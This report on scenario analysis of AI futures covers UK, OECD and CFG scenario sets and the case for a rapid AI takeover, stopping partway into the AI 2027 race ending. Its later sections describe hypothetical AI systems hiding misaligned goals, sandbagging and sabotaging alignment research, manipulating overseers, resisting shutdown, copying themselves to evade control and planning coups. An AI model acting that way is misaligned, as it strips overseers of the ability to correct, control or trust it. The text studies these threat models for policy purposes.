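# Scenario Analysis of AI Futures: Rapid Takeover, Gradual Takeover and Lock-in

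## What scenarios are, and the terms needed to discuss AI futures

Scenario analysis is a method of reasoning about an uncertain future. Analysts describe several ways events could unfold, then ask what each would require of the people living through it. American military planners adopted the method after the Second World War, oil companies followed in the late 1960s, and governments use it widely today. Researchers and officials now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where one of the main worries is that people could lose control of their societies, suddenly or gradually, and be unable to regain it.

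A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way the future could unfold, usually one of a set. For decades, people in the field complained that nobody agreed on what the word meant. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested this complaint by gathering more than 400 full and partial definitions, and found that they had much in common. In the definition they assembled, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future. It deals with forces outside the organisation that uses it, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives.

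A forecast puts a probability or a date on an event. In a 2023 survey, for instance, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this date alongside earlier and later estimates. A scenario might describe how laboratories, armies and voters behave in the years before such machines arrive, and it need not carry a probability. Pierre Wack, the planner who made scenarios famous at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Tomorrow usually resembles today, so people come to rely on forecasts, which then fail at the turning points. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1%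 in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

A scenario also differs from a plan, which sets out what someone intends to do. Scenarios describe the conditions in which a plan would have to work. The five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contain no policy response from the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

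Scenario analysis grew out of planning for all-out nuclear war. Herman Kahn, a physicist, joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. Generals had no experience of such a war to draw on, and according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, the work of preparing for it fell to mathematicians and theorists. Kahn made up for the lack of real cases by inventing hypothetical ones. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", and said it could stand in for case histories where real ones were scarce. Writing one also forced the analyst to deal with details he could skip in an abstract argument. The name came from the film business. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound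 dignified enough.

Critics told Kahn that only a paranoid person could imagine such crises, and that stories so far from reality might mislead people. He replied to the first charge that a planner's job is to think about what can go wrong. He replied to the second that a scenario is not a prediction, so critics should attack particular scenarios rather than the method. But if a scenario is not a prediction, events cannot refute it, and readers need another way to judge it. Kahn suggested plausibility, but warned against relying on it too much, since history keeps producing sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

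Shell turned to scenarios because it was uneasy about its own forecasts. From 1965 the company ran a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed conditions would continue much as before. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, knew of Kahn's approach and tried the simplest version of it, combining two uncertainties into four scenarios. The uncertainties were the supply of natural gas and the French government's policy on oil imports and sales. The scenarios gave managers little help with decisions. A wider set in 1971 was no more useful to Shell's top management, because it described the uncertainties without giving them a basis for judgment.

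Wack's team then examined each oil-producing country's motives, asking how much oil it had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. They judged that no country ranked high on both, so the countries with the most oil had good reason to hold it back. In September 1972 they showed top management two families of scenarios. In the first, supply was disrupted in 1975 (the actual oil embargo came in October 1973). In the second, oil stayed plentiful, and the team spelled out what that would require. One version needed three miracles at once: large finds in every oil province, producers content to sell their reserves for money they could not use, and no war, accident or jump in demand while the world had no spare capacity.

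This story is weaker evidence that scenarios work than management writers have often claimed. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. The scenarios' oil prices were also too low. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the most extreme case in the scenario book of January 1973 had oil rising to $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist a year later, had guessed $10 to $12, and by his account the actual rise was in line with that. Still, the scenarios greatly widened the range of prices Shell considered, since a company forecasting paper of January 1971 had allowed for no more than $2.75 by 1975.

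Shell was not the only oil company to foresee supply problems. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) notes that others also warned governments of shortages, and *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) mentions a BP study that expected producers to constrain supply. Andersson writes of a "mythologization" of scenarios in the management literature of the 1980s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) attributes much of the method's standing to the charisma of its practitioners. Fosbrook has also questioned whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull applauds this scepticism but found evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did affect them.

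Scenario work also encouraged Shell to make a failed investment in nuclear power. Shell bought half of a reactor business in 1973 and gave it up in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be profitable. Jefferson still calls the ability to think in alternative futures "a huge advantage" for Shell. He may be right, but he was a member of the scenario team, and there is no way to test how Shell would have done in 1973 without the team. The evidence indicates that the team understood why producers would restrict supply and persuaded a minority of the company to prepare. The team also expected the shock about two years later than it came, and its price forecast was little more than half of the actual price.

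### Exploratory, predictive and prescriptive scenarios

Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, describe two older approaches to scenarios. An American school came to attach probabilities to outcomes, despite Kahn's own disclaimer, and a French school was more concerned with what should happen. At Shell, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland avoided both and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

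Scenarios about AI can be grouped by the same three aims. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, presents five futures without estimating how likely each one is. Predictive scenarios describe what their authors think is most likely. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, does this by following a race to build ever more capable AI. Prescriptive scenarios, such as *AI 2040*, show a recommended course of action being carried out.

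Each kind of scenario needs a different test. Events can prove a predictive scenario wrong but not an exploratory one, which fails if it contradicts itself or leaves its users no better prepared. A prescriptive scenario should be judged by whether anyone could carry out the course it recommends and whether doing so would produce the promised results. In practice, people blur the kinds and tend to read any scenario as a forecast. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios at a time, managers were tempted to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the planners usually offered two.

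### Risk and deep uncertainty

Shell's managers routinely decided whether to put $5 million or $50 million into exploring for oil, and Wack wondered why people so used to uncertainty could do nothing with his early scenarios. He concluded that the uncertainty in oil exploration is structured. Geologists have theories and can compare rock formations, and a company can spread its investments. Such situations involve risk, meaning that people know the possible outcomes and have some idea of the odds from past cases.

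Under deep uncertainty, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The Government Office for Science bases its case for scenarios on this distinction and says that more data or calculation cannot resolve such uncertainty. Kahn made a similar point in 1967, writing that future events may not be among those people have learned are possible, and that "we should expect to go on being surprised."

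Much of this applies to advanced AI. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, but nobody has a record of earlier societies that built machines more capable than themselves. Convergence Analysis, a group that promotes scenario planning for AI policy, cites a tournament in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records debated the risk of human extinction from AI. The two groups' estimates did not converge, even though participants had months to debate and were rewarded for persuading one another.

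Surveys also have problems. The researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2047 for machines better than humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Adopting a technology takes time, but 69 years is a very large gap. Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

For this reason they recommend that governments follow the practice of military planners, who prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how probable it is. Military planners pick contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would take work to prepare for. Governments can choose a strategy that succeeds in every scenario without estimating probabilities. But Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody eventually has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

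Some of the future is also already settled. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, flooding will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. He called such events predetermined elements, and thought that serious planning had to separate them from critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. The nearest equivalents for AI are trends in computing power and investment. These are much less certain than the flood, but Sarma and colleagues think they have predictive value.

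### The vocabulary of AI futures

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveyed the tools for studying where AI might lead, from novels to expert surveys and role-play, and found none that reliably predicts it. He thought they were useful partly because they give people a common language. Several terms in that language sound alike but mean different things, so they need to be used with care.

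Alignment means that an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. If someone asks a system to raise sales and it falsifies the sales figures instead, it is misaligned. The intentions do not have to be good, so an AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator.

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and it can be fast or slow. A takeoff driven by AI systems speeding up AI research is usually called an intelligence explosion.

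Takeover happens when effective control over society passes from people in general to AI systems, or to a few people who command them. Formal institutions can survive this, so a parliament might go on voting while AI systems draft every bill, estimate its cost and enforce it, and no member can check their work. A rapid takeover is complete within days to months, and usually involves AI systems that act against human wishes. A gradual takeover happens through small transfers of control over years or decades, with or without any AI seeking power. In the form that researchers call gradual disempowerment, no AI seeks power, and people lose influence because nobody needs them any longer. Misalignment does not determine how fast a takeover happens. Avin writes that superintelligent systems that do not share humanity's interests might make the planet uninhabitable either gradually or rapidly.

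Lock-in is a state in which an important feature of civilisation, such as who rules or which values are pursued, stays fixed for a very long time. The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It may pass unnoticed, well before the outcome is visible. In Wack's example, the rain that will flood Benares has already fallen upstream, though the city will stay dry for several more days.

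Takeoff, takeover and lock-in concern three separate questions: how fast AI capability grows, how control passes, and whether anyone can undo the result. A fast takeoff need not bring a rapid takeover, and a takeover need not be permanent, though discussions of AI often assume otherwise. Suppose AI improves slowly over thirty years. In the twentieth year, a group of officers uses military AI systems to seize power in a week. Four years later the officers fall out, part of the army changes sides, and elections resume. This scenario combines a slow takeoff with a rapid takeover and has no lock-in.

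The answer to one question can depend on the answer to another. If they considered only timing, many people would prefer human-level AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five. Convergence Analysis points out that this preference could reverse if alignment turned out to be easy, because earlier arrival would bring the benefits sooner. Analysts therefore have to consider combinations of answers, and the number of combinations grows quickly as questions are added.

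## How governments and researchers build sets of AI scenarios

The British government has twice narrowed the many possible AI futures to a few scenarios that officials could use. It first did this in 2023, when the Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice, consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. They worked quickly because the government wanted the results for the AI Safety Summit it was hosting that November. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the process.

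The office combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible values of each uncertainty, form every combination, and discard the internally inconsistent ones.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

The analysts began with 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how much countries cooperate. Safety, for instance, included whether people can control AI systems and understand how they work, and whether people let AI run critical infrastructure.

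For each of the five uncertainties, the analysts described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems answer requests under human supervision and cannot improve themselves. At the high end, an early form of general AI sets its own goals, acts without human input and improves itself. The office admitted that two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistically simple, but this limited the number of combinations to 32 (2⁵).

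The office next tested the outcomes in pairs to see which could not occur together. Ten outcomes form only 40 pairs in which the two outcomes belong to different uncertainties. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still take 2³ settings. A few such judgements can therefore eliminate many combinations. The office got down to 13, and experts then voted to help choose five. They were looking for a diverse and interesting set, so a scenario's selection does not indicate how likely it is. Finally, the writers turned each chosen combination into a story, restoring the detail that the two-way split had removed.

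The consistency check removed only the worst combinations. Experts thought high capability fitted best with tight control by large technology companies, because powerful models need so much data and computing power. Yet one of the final five scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", has top scores for both capability and open access. To make this believable, the writers imagined that open source developers learn to link several narrower systems into highly capable agents, using less computing power, and that the big laboratories take a few weeks to catch up. So whether a combination counts as coherent depends partly on whether any of the participants can think of a way it could happen.

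### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set. It kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption, since a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale are relative, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The scenarios follow three trajectories, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off.

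| Scenario | Progress by 2030 | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

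A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high security score means AI systems act as intended and stay under human control. The scores are rough judgments. For example, the office gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in its main text and a 2 in an annex.

Scenarios with the same capability score can have very different outcomes, depending on other factors. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many jobs that can be done remotely, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

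In 2023 the office treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030, and left it out of its five scenarios. By 2026 it had made a similar possibility into a full scenario, Take-Off. In this scenario, AI systems automate AI research, improve rapidly, and outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired the goal of resisting human control during training, and its operators have not noticed. They dismiss safety concerns because they are racing China, and they give the AI control of critical systems.

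Analysts can strike out a future with high labour displacement and low adoption, because firms cannot replace large numbers of workers with systems they barely use. The office accepts that significant displacement would require higher adoption, and it revised its own earlier work accordingly. The 2023 scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored only 3 for use, so the office raised adoption to 5 when it turned the scenario into Transformation Economy. Using only the two extremes of each of the six uncertainties would give 64 combinations, and striking out this one pair would remove 16. The full five-point scales give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and ruling out every case in which displacement is 4 or 5 and adoption is 1 or 2 would remove 2,500 of them.

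The office mentions an exception to this verdict, since uneven adoption could still displace many people. If a few very large employers automated their call centres and accounts departments while all other employers held back, average adoption would be low but job losses would be heavy. Low adoption and heavy job losses are incompatible only if adoption means how deeply AI is used in the places where most people work.

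A set of scenarios can also leave out a future that nobody has shown to be incoherent. Every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The office generally assumes that better systems attract more users, but it concedes that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable. Some researchers expect this combination of high capability and low adoption, and officials who rely on these five scenarios will not test policies against it.

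### Coping with millions of combinations

The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as uncertainties are added. In an example from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, ten uncertainties with five values each produce 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, scenarios. Reviewing each for one minute, without a break, would take about eighteen and a half years. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for straightforward reasoning at around four to six uncertainties, depending on how many values each can take.

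Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to keep much more of the detail and use software to reduce it. They described the future of AI along 14 dimensions, including the speed of takeoff, the region that leads and the state of international governance, each with three or four possible conditions. By their count, this makes 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, but their printed multiplication uses only 46 conditions, and a forty-seventh would bring the total to around 20 million. The conditions form only about a thousand pairs, however, and a computer can easily score them all.

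They asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would affect security and stability. They averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions, removed the pairs that made no logical sense, and grouped the rest into clusters. From these clusters they built four scenarios, named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Survey respondents were uncertain about a future dominated by one powerful AI agent and more confident in a world of many interacting agents. They were also increasingly concerned about alignment failures and AI systems that seek influence.

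Convergence Analysis points out that clusters of expert forecasts are only as reliable as the forecasts themselves, and that poor forecasts were the reason for turning to scenarios. Averaging expert ratings can also overstate how likely conditions are to occur together. Experts might think a fast takeoff and strong international governance are each likely, but doubt that both would happen. An average of the separate ratings would still give the pair a high score, and a check for logical contradictions would not catch the problem because the two conditions are compatible.

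Analysts without a survey can use cruder methods. With ten uncertainties of five values each, they could fix the four least important at a single value, which would leave 15,625 combinations. Keeping only the two extremes of the remaining six would leave 64. They could also keep only the most likely value of each uncertainty, though they would then have to forecast which value that is. Another option is to keep only the worst value of each, but these may not combine into the worst future. For example, Convergence Analysis notes that an AI accident could serve as a warning and lead people to prepare better for greater dangers.

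Another option is to consider each uncertainty separately. Hua and Belfield did this when studying how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. By Convergence Analysis's count, their uncertainties could combine in 486 ways, so they asked how each uncertainty alone would affect enforcement. This is manageable, but it hides interactions between uncertainties, such as the difficulty of alignment and the best time for human-level AI to arrive.

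*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, uses a diagram to show how 26 factors that raise or lower the probability of an existential catastrophe interact. Each factor has its own set of smaller factors. An analyst can represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects through the diagram. Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile because it works only if the diagram shows the causes correctly, and nobody has seen events of this kind before.

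The choice of uncertainties matters as much as the method for combining them. Convergence Analysis calls them "strategic parameters", a term it takes from the researcher Matthijs Maas for features of the world that determine which policies would work. Examples include when transformative AI arrives, how fast the takeoff is and how hard alignment is. Some parameters are facts that nobody can alter, while others describe policies that somebody could adopt. A parameter can also be fixed for one body but open to influence by another. In the British set, the health department has to take global cooperation as given, but the Foreign Office spends much of its time trying to change it.

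### The OECD and Centre for Future Generations sets

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses them to discuss what AI may soon be able to do. Because the scenarios vary only in AI capability, readers can see what depends on technical progress alone, but not who would control the systems or how people would use them.

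The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios in *The future of AI* in July 2025. They range from a new AI winter (a collapse of progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion, and cover the effects on economic growth, geopolitics, the social contract, security and human agency. CFG used structured methods, real events and expert opinion to choose the scenarios most relevant to policymaking.

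The OECD and CFG both include a future in which progress more or less stops, but the British office does not. The evidence favours the British choice. The office cites METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found that the length of software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could still stall, but it would now stall at a high level of capability. For much the same reason, the office concluded that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively and replaced its 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn".

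| Set | Horizon | Uncertainties | Loss of control | Lock-in | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 2030 | Five, with two extremes each | Autonomous agents cause serious harm in one scenario; superintelligence is a wildcard | Not one of the uncertainties | None |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | 2030, with short outlooks to 2040 | Six, scored from 1 to 5 | Central to Take-Off; rogue systems in Open Frontier; gradual loss of influence in Transformation Economy | Only in remarks about entrenched advantages | None |
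| OECD, 2026 | 2030 | One: the pace of AI progress | Outside the scenarios | Outside the scenarios | None |
| CFG, 2025 | Far enough to include an intelligence explosion | The course of AI progress and its effects in five areas | Human agency is one of the five areas | Not one of the five areas | Chosen for plausibility and variety |

Many forecasters disagree with leaving out probabilities. The table also shows that few of these sets deal directly with lock-in, although lock-in could matter more than anything else they cover.

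### How officials use the scenarios

Officials use such sets mainly to find out where a policy would fail. In a stress test, a team considers a proposed policy in each scenario, asks who would gain or lose, and looks for changes that would help in several of them. For example, a government might plan to use income tax to pay for a scheme to retrain office workers. In Slow Burn, few people need the scheme. In Transformation Economy, many do, but tax revenue from wages falls as demand for the scheme rises. The team can conclude, without knowing which future is coming, that the scheme needs another source of money.

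The office also asks teams how they would know which scenario the world was moving towards, and its evidence suggests some indicators. In its 2026 report, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed equivalent closed models by about three months. That gap grows to around 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario and narrows significantly in Open Frontier, so officials could watch which way it moves. They could also track how much freedom people give AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI act, for example by transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data.

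Such indicators would work badly in the Take-Off scenario. The leading system hides its goals, so incidents look isolated and repairs seem to succeed. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its operators carry on. Officials who watched only for visible failures might conclude they were in the Transformation Economy scenario, where AI systems are generally safe.

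The office suggests making contingency plans for three kinds of shock: a policy unexpectedly fails, a trend unexpectedly stops, or something unforeseen happens. For example, the government and the leading laboratories might agree on safety checks, then find that nobody can test a general system in every use. Officials can also work backwards from a future they want, listing the steps that would lead to it and separating those Britain controls from those it can only influence.

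The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the 2026 scenarios to its own work. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then asked how each would affect patients, staff, the care system and equity, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the scenarios were credible. This saved effort, but it left the department with no scenario in which AI falls short. A health service that plans its staffing around AI systems could get into serious trouble if they prove unreliable.

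A stress test also needs a definition of failure. For the most serious risks, Convergence Analysis recommends judging strategies against threat models, which describe routes to an existential catastrophe, and theories of victory, which describe routes to avoiding one. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or permanent disempowerment or dystopia. Kilian and colleagues sort the risks from AI into misuse, accidents, the actions of AI agents themselves, and structural risks, which arise from how AI changes its surroundings, for instance by weakening trust between nuclear powers. Many events in these categories would be terrible but not existential, and Convergence Analysis says researchers have not yet established which threat models are both plausible and existential.

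It requires a theory of victory to be plausible, guide action and keep working over time. To keep working, a strategy has to keep lowering the annual risk of catastrophe. If that risk stayed at 1% a year, the total risk over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Spelling out such futures may also do harm. In its research agenda for 2024, Convergence Analysis warned that detailed scenarios of advanced AI could attract investment and intensify the competition to build it.

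### What a 2030 horizon leaves out

Over the four years from 2026 to 2030, the same 1% annual risk adds up to about 4%, which an official might reasonably put aside. A short horizon keeps the writers close to the evidence and suits departments that plan a few years ahead, but it is a poor fit for questions about takeover and lock-in, where most of the harm may come later.

Take-Off ends in 2030, just as these questions become urgent. By then the leading AI system controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. The office's short outlook to 2040 says that AI systems could take extreme measures to keep or gain power and, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity's existence. Readers learn how people got into danger, but very little about how AI would gain control or whether anyone could take it back.

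Slower processes get even less attention. In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally do what their operators intend, but people overrule them less and less often. The outlook to 2040 is that humans will become increasingly disempowered as they hand over more decisions, even if the systems remain secure. Since AI reaches this level only in 2029, the scenario covers just the first year or two of this process. The office comes closest to discussing lock-in when it warns that the United States could entrench its lead, or that Britain could settle into a two-tier economy, with a small elite that owns assets and a majority in insecure, badly paid work, but it does not consider how long either would last.

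Leaving out the British government's response keeps the scenarios usable as tests, but the office concedes in its 2023 report that it is implausible for a government to do nothing until 2030. Most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action, so the rule also led the office to exclude largely favourable futures from the 2023 set. A reader who took the five scenarios as a sample of what experts expected would therefore be too pessimistic.

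In 2026 the office added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule. The scenario turns out well partly because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, have established shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and it is hard to see how it could help establish those standards without adopting a policy.

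Other governments act freely in these scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems, and China has nationalised its AI sector. Only the British government does not act while unemployment climbs past recession levels. An official can therefore use the set to study what a crisis would look like, but not to judge how much time the government would have to act. Judging that would require scenarios in which the government responds at different times, both before and after the point of no return.

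## The case for a rapid takeover

The British government's Take-Off scenario stops in 2030, when a deceptive AI system runs critical systems and its operators suspect nothing. Several researchers have tried to work out what would happen next, and they think people could lose control of their societies within months. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, reduce the argument to three steps: people develop superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. Fuller versions usually contain six:

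1. AI systems do most of the work of AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. Their abilities grow faster than people's ability to check what they do.
3. Training gives them goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
4. They behave well while they are weak, because misbehaving would get them retrained or shut down.
5. They gain an advantage large enough to overcome all opposition.
6. People cannot take control back.

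### Where the argument came from

The first step in the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, wrote that once AI passed a critical point in improving itself, it would reach superintelligence within weeks or less. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes both statements, then criticises the argument built on them.

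The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage when its technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. A leading project might be six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts ten years, the rival stays close behind and can probably defend itself. If it lasts a week, the leader has superintelligence almost six months before the rival's takeoff begins. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days.

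Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't claim to know when or how AI would defeat humanity, but they compare superintelligence to a strong chess program, whose moves a beginner can't predict but can be confident of losing to. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose the goals the systems end up with. They add that an AI would not have to hate people to kill them, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people use both. *The problem*, a shorter essay they wrote with colleagues the same year, also points to narrow fields in which AI quickly surpassed people after catching up with them. One reader commented that the essay exaggerated this pattern.

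### Why its defenders believe each step

AI companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments, though researchers disagree about how much this speeds up progress. The argument for a rapid takeover requires AI systems to speed up their own improvement. A company can hire only so many good researchers, but it can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow, and those copies can work on a better version of themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, calls this his main worry for the very short term (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

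People still check the work at human speed. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that does more in a day than its supervisors can check in several days. The company hands part of the checking to an older AI model, which is less capable than the system it supervises, and the gap widens with each new version.

Developers also can't write goals directly into a modern AI system. They train it by rewarding good results, and they can reward only what they can see. If they can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, they will reward both, and the system may learn to look honest. The resulting goals can be dangerous without being malicious. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a warning from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton that AI may work out subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody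 intends harm. For instance, a system with a long research project to finish has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

A system that can plan would also see that open disobedience leads to retraining, so it has a reason to wait. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops pretending to obey. There is some evidence that AI systems could hide their intentions. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in public lectures in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. This doesn't show that any system has a long-term plan, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a loyal system and a patient disloyal one would behave in much the same way.

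Earlier writers often imagined AI taking over through a new technology such as molecular machines. In more recent scenarios, AI takes over because people already depend on it. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, thinks a group of rogue agents could gain control of an AI company and the development of later systems. By then, governments and armed forces might rely completely on those systems. Steckler (2026) quotes and disputes this account in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*.

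The final step in the argument is that nobody could undo the takeover. An AI system that has copied itself to many computers has no single off switch. Christiano adds that people might not agree on what was happening. If a government tried to shut AI down, the systems could recruit human allies and create confusion, and the public might not know whether to blame AI, the government or the technology companies.

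### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the fullest worked example of this argument. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI, and co-author Eli Lifland was a leading competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. The team started from the present day and asked what would happen next, one period at a time. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out events, and on comments from more than 100 people.

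The year in the scenario's title was the authors' single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most tasks. Many readers took it to mean that the authors expected AGI by 2027. In *Footnotes*, their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. These figures are compatible because AGI could arrive only slightly earlier than 2027 but much later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2030. The authors originally explained this in a footnote and moved the explanation to the introduction in November 2025.

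The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI system to help build the next.

| System | Date in the scenario | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with people working alone | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Code well under close management |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Nearly match the best human research engineers |
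| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times | Outperform the best human programmers |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Outperform any human at AI research |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. But progress in algorithms is only four times as fast, because other things are in short supply, including good judgment about which experiments to run. AI 2027 also estimates that about half of past AI progress came from more computing power, so overall progress only about doubles.

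China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the US and Chinese governments then treat AI as an arms race. By September, DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese AI company, is two months behind its American rival. The American company's Agent-4 mostly cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats its other instructions as annoying constraints. It secretly sabotages alignment research and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Then Agent-3, which helps monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to fail on purpose. The company's alignment researchers describe their concerns in a memo, a whistleblower leaks it, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

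### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by arranging the evidence its members want to see, and soon becomes an adviser to most senior officials. It considers an open coup in December 2027, but decides to wait because people could probably still switch it off.

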